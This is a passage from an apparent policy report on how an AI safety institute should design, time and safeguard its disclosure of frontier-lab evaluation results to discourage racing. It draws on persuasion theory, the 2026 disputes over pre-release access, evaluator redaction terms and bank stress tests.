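In Hinnosaar's contest, efforts near the equilibrium are strategic substitutes, so players display their effort to make others do less. In the races where a disaster would harm all the firms, a firm that slows down makes slowing down more attractive to its rival, at least once the risk is high enough. Because the firms compete repeatedly, each can also threaten to race if the other does.

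Before an institute publishes what laboratories are doing, it should ask how a rival would react to seeing one of them slow down. It should publish if the rival would slow down too, but publishing is risky if the rival would take the chance to pull ahead. Leaders of the big American firms have voiced support for slowing down, which suggests their firms would follow a rival that did, but outsiders can't easily check whether they mean it. A developer that hasn't voiced such support may try to pull ahead.

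Contest theorists also agree less about disclosing capability than about disclosing effort. In *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* (2022), a designer reveals how much one contestant values the prize, which only that contestant knows. Full disclosure produces the most total effort if that contestant never values the prize more than its rival does. For other ranges of values, the best rule pools some cases. A designer who wants less effort can therefore rule out full disclosure in the first case, but has no general rule to copy. Hinnosaar leaves out this kind of private information, and mentions Bimpikis and co-authors among those who design contests with it.

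### Choose a timetable

An institute can publish a result at once, after a fixed delay, on set dates, or when an event triggers it. The right choice differs for the two kinds of news.

News that a laboratory has broken a commitment should come quickly, because the laboratory can build a lead until others find out. Under scheduled reports, a laboratory that speeds up the day after one report goes unnoticed until the next. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the interval between reports and the time the institute needs to prepare them could therefore total at most ten and a half months.

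Random checks can be less frequent than scheduled ones. Each extra month of secrecy adds less to a cheat's profit than the month before, so an uncertain delay is worth less to the cheat than a certain one of the same average length. If checks are random and the institute reports at once, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of cheating allows an average of up to two years between checks at a hazard of 0.9. At a hazard of 0.6, randomness has almost no advantage, since it can only raise the average from 1.5 months to about 1.7.

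For news about capability, a delay works like a vague message, because the gap may have changed since the test. Suppose that the follower from the single-laboratory example races when it thinks the chance of a close race is above 0.4. Let p be its prior and ρ the share of the old information that is still valid, which halves every six months. On reading an old result, the follower's belief becomes

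after "close": p + (1 − p)ρ

after "far": p(1 − ρ)

If p is 0.3, the follower does not race without news, but an alarming result makes it race unless ρ has fallen to 1/7, which takes about 17 months. If p is 0.6, the follower is already racing, and only a reassuring result can stop it. That works only while ρ is at least 1/3, which is about the first nine and a half months.

An institute should therefore release capability results promptly when laboratories are already racing, and wait when they are not. But delay can't prevent racing as well as the best vague category can. At a prior of 0.6, the follower races 60 per cent of the time if the results come out within nine and a half months, and always races if they come out later. Under the two-message rule, it races 33 per cent of the time.

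A clear advantage of a regular timetable is that the institute can't choose when to publish, so a quiet month isn't a sign that it is withholding bad news. A laboratory chooses when to announce its own results, which makes its silence harder to interpret. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible and can reveal or hide their success. In equilibrium, a firm announces an early success, hides a later one and eventually gives up if it has none. Early silence from a rival is therefore evidence that it hasn't succeeded. If the stage is initially as likely to be possible as not, and a firm would succeed at a possible stage once per unit of time on average, half a unit of its own failure lowers its belief that the stage is possible from 0.5 to 0.38, and the rival's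 silence lowers it further to 0.27. Later silence could mean either that the rival has failed or that it is secretly ahead. An institute that reports on fixed dates removes some of that doubt.

But scheduled reports can also prolong a race. In an earlier version of the contest with a countdown, Rayo, Ely and colleagues find that the designer gets the most effort from contestants by dividing the contest into cycles of fixed length. At the end of each cycle, if nobody has succeeded, the designer announces this and the contest continues. A regular bulletin saying that no laboratory has yet reached some dramatic capability could work the same way, since every laboratory would know that the prize is still available.

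Tying publication to a trigger carries a similar risk when the trigger is a breakthrough. *Chasing Contests* (2024) compares announcing a chaser's first breakthrough immediately with announcing only the final result, as ways to motivate contestants without handicapping either. If an institute promised to announce when the first laboratory crossed a capability threshold, the announcement might start something like Ely and colleagues' countdown, with every other laboratory rushing to follow.

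A trigger works better for reporting a breach of the ceiling. If the institute has promised to report any breach as soon as it finds one, each laboratory can infer from silence that the others were under the ceiling at the last check. Laboratories need that assurance to keep holding back, and it reveals little about who is ahead. As in Makris and Renou's multi-round games, the institute must also plan for laboratories that disobey. It should announce beforehand what it will publish after a breach, because the threat to race again works only if rivals will hear about the breach.

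## Secure access to results and make the rule believable

An institute can apply its rule only to models it gets to test, and laboratories react to its messages only if they believe it follows the rule. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

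### What happened in September 2026

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

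The likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) states that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 fits this explanation. The company said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September.

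The Trump administration dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. In Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says he is "very confident" that AISI will be able to test the latest models but declines to call the arrangement permanent.

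Nobody involved gave fear of publication as a reason, so the episode is poor evidence that a disclosure rule drives laboratories away. It does show that access can end quickly and that the decision may not be the laboratory's. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* mentions another case, in which US export controls temporarily forced Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models.

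A law would solve only part of this. The Commons committee wants statutory access, but it also notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction.

### When a laboratory would rather not be tested

A leading laboratory that cares about its rival's behaviour will compare the institute's rule with having no test. The follower in the earlier example races when it puts the chance of a close race above 0.4. If its starting belief is 0.6, both full disclosure and the best vague rule make it race less, so the leader gains from either. If its starting belief is 0.3, it does not race without a test, and full disclosure can only make it more likely to, which gives the leader a reason to avoid testing.

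Refusing may not help the leader, though, because the follower can draw conclusions from a missing result. Suppose that leaders refuse whenever the gap is close. With a starting belief of 0.3, the follower stays calm after a missing result only if at least 64 per cent of the leaders with a large gap are also missing, for unrelated reasons:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64) ≈ 0.4

Refusal therefore hides a close race only when many models are untested. The White House request gave OpenAI and Anthropic an innocent reason to be missing for those 17 days.

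An institute also decides whether to disclose that a developer has refused it access. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked which American developers had given AISI early access to their latest models. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Wired-Gov reported that a Commons committee had taken the opposite view in May 2024, when it asked the next government to name developers that did not submit their models. Naming them puts pressure on laboratories, but rivals may take a missing submission caused by a legal dispute or a foreign government as a sign that the race is close.

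The institute can avoid much of this by asking for consent early. A laboratory that signs up for a year of tests before it knows how its next model compares reveals nothing by signing. It also judges the rule by its average effect, which favours signing at a starting belief of 0.6. Hirshleifer's farmers likewise had to agree to share the harvest before the forecast came out. The agreement should contain the disclosure rule, so that laboratories know before signing what the institute will publish.

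A developer that consents in advance can still be tempted to withdraw when it expects a bad result. An institute without legal powers can only make withdrawal visible, for example by publishing the list of participants at the start of the year and reporting any departures on a fixed date.

### Who may edit the evaluators' reports

Some laboratories now let outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators' contracts determine who can change a finding before rivals see it, so the contracts are also disclosure rules.

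Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that evaluators from METR would get access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), there are six evaluators, and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions, which it says are needed because some evidence would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

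METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a company can remove without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

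METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It warned that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

If the aim is to discourage racing, it makes sense to publish the conclusion and withhold the evidence that would help a rival catch up. But the company chooses what to cut after reading the draft, so it could remove the evidence for a finding it disliked and give the same reason, and readers would have no way to tell. METR's right to report the redactions limits this problem, because readers at least know how much of the argument they cannot check.

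If a company had the right to delay reports and used it only for unwelcome ones, rivals would learn to treat a late report as bad news. A fixed delay for every report would give the company the same time to fix a security hole without sending that signal.

A public institute could improve on these terms with an agreement that lists in advance the kinds of information a laboratory may remove, gives the laboratory no veto, sets the same delay for all reports, and requires each report to describe the kind of material removed. California's law already imposes a similar requirement on developers that redact their own published summaries.

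### Why an institute would break its own rule

Even with full access, an institute has a reason to depart from the rule it announced. In the earlier example, the gap is close in 54 of 90 tests. Under the two-message rule, the institute reports 30 of those as "close contest" and the other 60 tests as "no clear contest", a message just reassuring enough to keep the follower careful.

Suppose the gap is close and the rule calls for "close contest". The institute knows that the follower will race if it hears this and stay careful if it hears "no clear contest". An institute that wants to prevent races would like to send "no clear contest" in this case and in the other 29. But if it always does so, the message gives the follower no information. The follower's belief stays at 0.6 and it races in all 90 tests, so an institute that is free to choose the message each time prevents no races.

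An institute can break its rule without lying outright. It could reclassify a borderline gap, choose a benchmark on which the follower looks weaker, or wait for a better-timed result. Ministers may also put pressure on the institute, since they can want a reassuring message as much as it does, or an alarming one if they are asking for money.

The rule must at least be announced, because laboratories cannot work out what a message means without reading it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the US government had finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it.

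Repeated testing gives the institute a reason to keep its rule. Suppose it counts each test without a race as worth 1, values the next test at 0.95 times this one, and would permanently lose the laboratories' trust if they caught it cheating. Keeping their trust is worth 2/3 × 0.95/0.05, or about 12.7 tests without a race, and cheating gains one. The institute therefore keeps its rule as long as the chance of getting caught is above about 8 per cent. A minister who expects to leave soon and values the next test at only half of this one would cheat even if detection were certain, because keeping the laboratories' trust would then be worth only 2/3 of a test without a race, less than the gain from cheating.

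Breaches are hard to detect when the rule uses a coin toss, because any single "no clear contest" message is consistent with the rule, whatever the gap turns out to be. Laboratories can only count how often each message appears. Under the rule, a third of the messages should be "close contest", so ten "no clear contest" messages in a row would happen by chance only 1.7 per cent of the time, but five in a row would happen 13 per cent of the time. Real gaps also persist from one test to the next, which makes long runs more likely and the count less useful.

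A fixed cut-off is much easier to check. If the institute has promised to report "close contest" whenever the gap is below 10 points, one leaked score can expose a breach. The institute could also publish the underlying gaps after a long enough delay, so that anyone could compare every past message with the rule. In the earlier example, where old information loses half its value every six months, a result showing a close race stops alarming a calm follower after about 17 months. Rivals would still learn a little about the present from the old results.

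### Rules that survive some interference

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies what a sender can still achieve when its commitment is imperfect. In its model, an official report follows the announced rule with some probability, called its credibility. Otherwise the sender can replace the report with any message it likes, and the receiver can't tell which has happened.

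In the follower's case, if interference always produces "no clear contest", the institute has to write a stricter rule to keep the follower's belief at 0.4. That rule sends fewer reassuring messages in close cases, which leaves room for the improper ones caused by interference.

| Chance that the rule is followed | Close cases in which the rule itself may reassure | How often the follower races |
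|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 33% |
| 90% | 38% | 33% |
| 75% | 26% | 33% |
| 60% | 7% | 33% |
| 55% | none | 100% |

A low probability of interference does no harm, provided that the laboratories know the probability and the institute has allowed for it. Below a credibility of 5/9, or about 56 per cent, the follower ignores every message, because even a rule that always reported close cases truthfully could not make up for the improper ones. Lipnowski and colleagues find more generally that a small loss of credibility can bring a large loss of influence. They also find cases in which the receiver is better off with a less credible sender, because the sender has to reveal more.

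An institute that ignores the risk of interference does badly even when that risk is much lower. If it keeps the original 44 per cent and the chance of interference is 10 per cent, the follower's belief after "no clear contest" is 0.43, and the follower always races. The safety margin suggested earlier, which aims at a belief of 0.35, works for a chance of interference up to about 13 per cent, which is a second reason to leave a margin.

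In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2024) study settings where outsiders can check only how often a sender uses each message. They call a rule credible if the sender could not gain by changing which cases get which message while keeping the totals the same. Every rule is credible when the sender cares only about what the receiver does, not about the state.

An institute probably does care about the state, because a race between close rivals is more dangerous than a race against a distant leader. Suppose a race does harm 1 when the gap is close and 0.5 when it is far. In the 90 tests, the institute should send 30 "close contest" messages, all in close cases, for a total harm of 30. It could secretly send all 30 in far cases instead, and "no clear contest" in the other 60. The number of each message would still match the rule, but the harm would fall to 15 as long as the follower believed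 the messages. A follower that expected this would estimate a 54/60 = 0.9 chance of a close race after "no clear contest", and would race.

No informative rule passes this test in the example. Any rule that a follower would obey makes the follower race in some close cases and stay careful in some far ones, and the institute would always want to swap the messages it sends in those cases. Lin and Liu find something similar in the market for used cars, where a seller cannot credibly disclose anything useful. Publishing yearly totals of each message is therefore not enough to make an institute trustworthy. Someone also has to check individual cases, perhaps an auditor with access to the scores or the public once the results are old.

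Arieli and Stewart (2026) are more optimistic in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*. Their sender makes no promise. It privately chooses which tests to run, sees the results and discloses any it likes. It can't forge a result, and the receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run. The sender can still do as well as a fully committed one if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a "punishing" response that the sender never prefers to what the receiver would do under the best rule. For an institute, that response is racing, since the institute prefers a careful follower whatever the gap.

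The sender repeats one test as often as it can and discloses the most favourable result. The receiver allows for this, so the test has to be stricter than one the sender could run only once. The test always reassures the follower when the gap is wide, and the remaining design choice is how often it may also do so when the gap is narrow.

| Average number of tests the institute can run | Close cases in which a single test reassures |
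|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 17% |

In this case the number of tests averages two, and the chance of being able to run another is always one half. A reassuring result taken at face value would put the chance of a close race at 0.3. The follower knows it is seeing the best of an unknown number of attempts, so it raises this estimate to 0.4. It stays careful and races a third of the time, as before.

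An institute can therefore earn belief by publishing evidence that others can verify. But the result describes the equilibrium that is best for the sender, and laboratories could settle on a worse one. The follower must also have a good estimate of how many tests the institute could have run, which is hard for an outsider to know. Arieli and Stewart contrast their result with earlier work in which a sender gets close to the full-commitment outcome through reputation alone.

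Their condition that the sender can always run a test requires access to the leader's model. If an institute can't test the model in 10 per cent of cases, and the follower can see that there is no result, the follower keeps its belief of 0.6 and races in those cases. Racing then rises from 33 to 40 per cent, even if the institute always follows its rule.

### Do people respond to commitment as the theory says?

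*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tested this in a laboratory with human subjects. A computer drew one ball from three, two blue and one red, and one player, the sender, tried to persuade another, the receiver, about its colour. The receiver earned money for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red.

The sender first chose a rule linking colours to messages. It then learned the colour and could revise its choice. The experimenters set the probability that the original rule counted at 20, 80 or 100 per cent. In some sessions the sender could say anything, and in others it could stay silent but not lie about the colour.

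In theory, a fully committed sender always signals red when the ball is red and half the time when it is blue, so the receiver guesses red two-thirds of the time. If the sender can lie, the prediction is the same at 80 per cent commitment, because the sender can allow for the revisions, as in the table above. At 20 per cent commitment, the messages should be worthless, so the receiver should always guess blue. If the sender can't lie, less commitment should reveal more, because a sender with a red ball will prove it and the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue.

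As predicted, more commitment made subjects' messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could not, but the size of the effects did not match the theory. Some senders behaved as if they did not understand the value of commitment, revealing too little when they could lie and too much when they could not. As a result, verifiable messages were more informative than unverifiable ones even where the theory predicted no difference.

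Students guessing the colour of a ball have much less at stake than an AI company and no advisers to explain the game. Even so, the finding favours simple, checkable statements over carefully calculated vague ones, which depend on everyone understanding the value of a promise.

### Warnings about danger are harder to believe

An institute may also want to tell laboratories that a model is dangerous, and the same doubts apply more strongly to that message. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two laboratories that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

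The paper describes a trap in which each laboratory, afraid of losing its place in the race, sets too high a threshold of risk for taking action, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. Rivals may also suspect that a warning is exaggerated to slow them down. For a warning to be as credible as possible, the laboratory that receives it must be nearly able to verify the evidence itself.

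A calculation separate from the paper's model shows why the requirement is so strict. Suppose the sender of a false warning gains 3 if the rival believes it and loses 1 if the rival exposes it. Sending false warnings is then worthwhile unless the rival would expose at least three in four. If the sender lost 9 instead, exposing one in four would be enough to deter false warnings. Penalties could therefore replace some of the verification, but rivals in different countries would struggle to impose them.

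An institute seems well suited to act as a go-between because it isn't competing in the race and could inspect the evidence without passing on the secrets in it. But an institute whose stated aim is to slow the race gains from exaggerating danger, and laboratories know this. Laboratories also have reason to distrust another country's institute. For example, the US institute CAISI estimated that DeepSeek lagged by much more than DeepSeek's own figures implied, and a Chinese laboratory could easily discount that estimate as biased. A joint assessment by institutes from several countries would be harder to dismiss, especially if one of those countries had no leading laboratory.

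### What bank stress tests teach

Bank supervisors have faced these questions with far more at stake than any AI institute has had so far. In a stress test, a supervisor estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left.

In early 2009 investors didn't know which American banks were close to insolvency. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors tested the 19 largest, publishing their method on 24 April and the results for each bank on 7 May. In the adverse scenario, the banks would lose about $600 billion over two years, and ten of them had to raise a combined $75 billion in capital. The Treasury had promised to supply capital to any that could not raise it privately. Confidence improved, and most of those banks raised the money from investors.

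Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Shares fell at banks with larger shortfalls than expected. Only part of the detailed results was therefore new to investors, much as an AI institute adds little by publishing what rivals can measure themselves.

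Europe's first tests went worse. In July 2010 supervisors published results for 91 banks, of which seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. The big Irish banks passed, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In July 2011 the new European Banking Authority published much more detailed results, in which eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent in the adverse scenario, against a pass mark of 5 per cent.

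Dexia collapsed in October. The Belgian state bought its Belgian bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of its borrowing. The test had measured capital, but Dexia ran out of short-term funding. Later that month, using stricter requirements, the authority estimated that Europe's large banks were €106 billion short of capital. Readers had taken a pass on one measure as proof that the bank was sound, and they could make the same mistake if an AI institute labels two laboratories "no clear contest" on hacking tests alone.

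Even there, the German bank Helaba objected to how the 2011 test counted its capital and refused to let the authority publish its results. It then released its own version of the results.

*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) explains when a supervisor should keep results vague. Banks can insure one another against bad luck only while nobody knows which of them is weak. This is the Hirshleifer effect described at the start of the report. In a simplified version, four banks have assets worth 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and each must sell its assets for at least 1 to survive. If the supervisor publishes nothing, buyers pay the average value of 1 for each bank's assets, and all four survive. If it publishes every value, buyers pay each bank what its assets are worth, and the two weaker banks fail.

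In a crisis, every asset loses 0.1 and the average falls to 0.9. All four banks now fail if nothing is disclosed, and full disclosure saves two. The best rule reveals the weakest bank and gives the other three the same passing grade. Those three average exactly 1.0, so they survive. The follower's rule has the same structure and pools one group just above the point where people would stop cooperating.

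Goldstein and Leitner also show that the rule can become more complicated, with several cut-offs, when each bank knows the value of its own assets. A bank with assets worth 1.2 won't sell at 1.0 unless it has to. This is relevant to AI because laboratories also know their own capability.

The main lesson for an AI institute is to prepare before it publishes results. The American supervisors explained their method before they had results to defend, and they had a remedy ready for banks that did badly. Europe's supervisors were less prepared on both counts. They lost trust by passing banks too leniently, and publishing more detail did not restore it. An AI institute can easily explain its method in advance, but preparing a remedy is harder because it has no equivalent of Treasury capital. When it reports a close race, it can't offer the laboratories anything that makes the news harmless unless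 governments have arranged a joint slowdown for that case.

Other features of bank stress tests don't carry over to AI. Investors and depositors read a stress test and decide whether to run, while the most important readers of a result about an AI gap are the competitors themselves. Bank supervisors usually have legal powers over the banks they test. Events also reveal a bad stress test quickly. Dexia's collapse exposed the flaws in the 2011 test within three months. No comparable event would show that a "no clear contest" result was wrong, so an AI institute could get away with a bad rule for longer, and honest work would take longer to earn trust.

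### Is planned vagueness manipulation?

A public body can be accused of manipulation if it chooses its categories so that companies act differently than they would with full information. The follower would be better off knowing the truth, and the institute deliberately withholds part of it.

The usual reply is that an institute that announces its rule isn't lying. The follower knows that four in ten "no clear contest" cases are close, can ignore the message, and does no worse than if the institute said nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it bypasses people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. An announced disclosure rule relies on that capacity, because it works only if the follower reasons correctly about what the message means. It would also pass a test of publicity, under which a government should not adopt a policy it could not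 openly defend.

Another reply, which seems stronger to me, is that a laboratory has no claim to its rival's test results. The rival gave them to the institute in confidence, so a laboratory that learns only part of them loses nothing that belonged to it.

These replies fail if the rule is secret, if the institute departs from it, or if the label misleads an ordinary reader. Most legislators and journalists will see the words "no clear contest" but not the page that defines them. In the experiment with the coloured balls, even people who had the rules explained to them did not always reason as predicted. The institute should therefore print the odds with the message, for example that about four in ten such cases turn out to be close. In theory it loses nothing by doing so, because the follower already knows the odds.

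Private messages are harder to defend in this way, because those schemes depend on keeping each laboratory unsure of what its rival has heard.

Freedom-of-information law sets a further limit, because an institute inside a government department can't simply promise secrecy. In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for recorded information. The act exempts information that the authority obtained in confidence from someone else, but this may not cover a score that the institute produced by running its own test. It also exempts information whose release would harm commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. American law has a similar exemption for confidential commercial information obtained from a person outside the agency, which may also not cover results that the agency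 generated.

A successful request for the gap behind each "no clear contest" would turn the vague rule into full disclosure, at a time the institute did not choose. Laboratories that expected this would treat every vague message as temporary and might share less. Records of which laboratory received which private message would also be open to requests.

The British act also lets an authority refuse a request for information that it already intends to publish later, if waiting is reasonable and the public interest supports it. An institute that commits to releasing past gaps on a schedule would therefore have a better legal argument for withholding recent ones than an institute that planned to keep them secret for ever.

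## Test the rule against wrong assumptions

Laboratories may believe an institute completely and still race, because the institute has misjudged how worried they already are. In the one-laboratory example, the two-message rule reports "no clear contest" in every far case and in 4/9 of the close ones, which is just few enough to keep a follower with a prior of 0.6 careful. If its prior is 0.7, the same message leaves it with a posterior of

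(0.7 × 4/9) / (0.7 × 4/9 + 0.3) ≈ 0.51

and it races every time. Publishing the truth would have limited racing to 70 per cent.

The table shows how often the follower races if the institute designs its rule for one prior and the true figure is another.

| Rule | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.6 | Prior 0.7 | Prior 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule for 0.6 | 28% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Vague rule for 0.7 | 36% | 43% | 50% | 100% |
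| Vague rule for 0.8 | 42% | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| Full disclosure | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

The rule designed for a prior of 0.7 is more cautious, reporting only 2/7 of close cases as "no clear contest". It does 10 percentage points worse than the less cautious rule if the prior is really 0.6, but 50 points better if the prior is 0.7. An institute that considers only these two priors possible should therefore use the cautious rule if it thinks there is more than about a 16 per cent chance that the prior is 0.7.

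*Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) points out that the best scheme for one prior may do arbitrarily badly under another, even when the two priors are very close. Here, the rule designed for a prior of 0.6 makes the follower race every time if the prior is actually 0.61.

Assuming the wrong threshold has the same effect. If the follower loses 1.5 instead of 2 by racing against a distant leader, its threshold is 1/3, so a posterior of 0.4 no longer stops it from racing. Under a rule designed for a threshold of 1/3, the follower races 40 per cent of the time, whether its true threshold is 1/3 or 0.4.

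These failures come from ignoring small errors, and allowing for such errors usually does little harm. If the threshold lies between 0.39 and 0.41, designing for 0.39 raises racing only from 33.3 to 34.4 per cent. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that in almost every problem with one receiver and a finite number of states and actions, a sender who knows the receiver's payoffs to within a small error, and plans for that error, loses little.

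The exception involves a job candidate and a recruiter. The candidate values a long contract at 1 and a short one at 0.1, while the recruiter barely cares which one a qualified candidate gets. If the recruiter leans very slightly towards the short contract, no message can persuade the recruiter to offer the long one. An institute would face the same problem if it wanted a complete pause that laboratories would barely accept even when sure the gap was large.

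### Learn how much vagueness the follower will accept

With a prior p, a gain G and a loss L as before, the follower stays careful after "no clear contest" as long as the share of close cases that the institute reports this way is at most

k = L(1 − p) / (Gp)

In the example, k is (2 × 0.4)/(3 × 0.6), or 4/9. The institute needs to know only k, not the prior and the payoffs separately.

Li and Lin show how a designer can learn a receiver's belief from its actions by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. Here, the institute could first report half of the close cases as "no clear contest". The follower would race after that message, so k must be below 1/2. The institute could then try 1/4 and 3/8, and the follower would stay careful both times. If the institute stopped at 3/8, the follower would race 37.5 per cent of the time, about four percentage points more than under the best rule.

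A clever follower would race after "no clear contest" to look more worried than it is. At 3/8, this lowers its payoff by 0.2 on average, but it would gain 0.675 per test if the institute responded by publishing the truth from then on. Li and Lin deal with such bluffs by waiting a fixed number of rounds before using what the receiver did, which works if the receiver is impatient. A follower that values each test half as much as the one before would stop bluffing if the institute waited three tests. If it valued each test 0.9 times as much as the one before, the institute would have to wait 34 tests.

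Laboratories planning a long race are probably patient, and a wait of 34 tests could take years. Li and Lin also assume that the receiver's prior stays fixed, but every major release changes what laboratories believe about the gap. An institute can realistically use past reactions to rule out some values of k, but not to find its exact value.

### Allow for other sources of information

Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a sender who has a best guess about what else the receiver will learn but does not fully trust that guess. They propose that she first imagine a hostile source that sees her message and can add any true information, and keep only the rules that do as well as possible against it. Among these, she picks the one that works best if her guess is right.

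Their example involves another prosecutor. Half of the defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if she thinks the defendant is at least two-thirds likely to be guilty, and she gives the maximum sentence if a guilty defendant is at least as likely to have committed a felony as a misdemeanour. If nobody else gives evidence, the prosecutor does best by announcing "innocent" for half of the innocent defendants and "guilty" for everybody else. The average sentence across all defendants is then three-quarters of the maximum.

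That rule brings the judge's belief in guilt to exactly two-thirds. A hostile witness who occasionally proves a felony would push her belief just below that level in all the other cases, and she would acquit, so the prosecutor is guaranteed almost nothing. The robust rule identifies every innocent defendant but does not separate felonies from misdemeanours. It guarantees the prosecutor as much as full disclosure does, and earns half the maximum sentence if no witness appears.

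The follower's rule has the same weakness. In 90 tests, the institute reports "no clear contest" 60 times. Of those cases, 24 are close and 36 are far. Suppose that a product launch reveals one of the far gaps, and that the follower knows how often this happens. The follower relaxes in that case. In the other 59, the chance of a close race rises from 0.4 to 24/59, or 0.407, so it races. Revealing one far gap therefore raises the number of races from 30 to 89.

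The rule that aims at a posterior of 0.35 still works if a source exposes six far gaps, and the rule for a prior of 0.7 still works if it exposes twelve. But no rule that mixes close and far cases passes Dworczak and Pavan's test in this example, because a hostile source could always expose enough far gaps to make the outcome worse than under full disclosure. The robust rule is to say truthfully whether the gap is close or far. The institute can still hide the scores, or whether a far gap is 40 points or 70, if these details would not change what the follower does.

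This is a demanding standard. The vague rule leads to 24 fewer races than telling the truth if there is no such source, and 35 more if there is one, so an institute that puts the chance of such a source below about 40 per cent should still expect fewer races from the vague rule.

Imprecise reasoning by the follower can also undermine the rule. Suppose the follower usually makes the better choice but still races 12 per cent of the time when racing lowers its payoff by 1, and half the time when it is indifferent. Under a standard logistic choice model, it then races 67 per cent of the time with the original two-message rule and 61 per cent with full disclosure. The best vague rule, which labels only about one close case in six "no clear contest", leads to racing 56 per cent of the time.

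*Less Rational, More Transparent* (2026) studies imprecise receivers more generally. The sender's best rule is to reveal some states and send one common message for all the others, even if she doesn't know how rational the receiver is. This holds whether she plans for the worst payoff, the worst ratio to the ideal payoff or the largest regret. Her choice among these aims changes only how many states share the common message.

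### Does a laboratory that is far behind relax?

The rules also assume that a follower relaxes when it learns that the leader is far ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is the closest experiment on AI races. It recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more right away.

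The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points but risked losing everything. That risk grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers registered a prediction that players would be safer when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no difference. Players' measured taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

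After a round in which both players had chosen safety, being one step further behind was associated with 34 per cent higher odds of an unsafe choice (p = 0.048), equivalent to a rise in probability from 50 to 57 per cent. The estimate shrinks and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) if the analysis leaves out the player's opening move. The same model gives the opposite result for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, who were somewhat more likely to make another if they were ahead. The title therefore claims more than the data support.

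The rival's last move was a more reliable predictor. Among players that had just chosen the safe option, the odds of choosing the unsafe one next were 83 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the earlier assumption that racing by one player leads others to race, although the paper cautions against reading these associations as causal.

Even a player two steps behind after round five could catch up in four rounds by choosing the unsafe option each time, if its rival stayed safe. The race lasted that long 41 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether distant followers give up. It also did not vary what players were told, since both saw each other's progress, last move and accumulated risk throughout.

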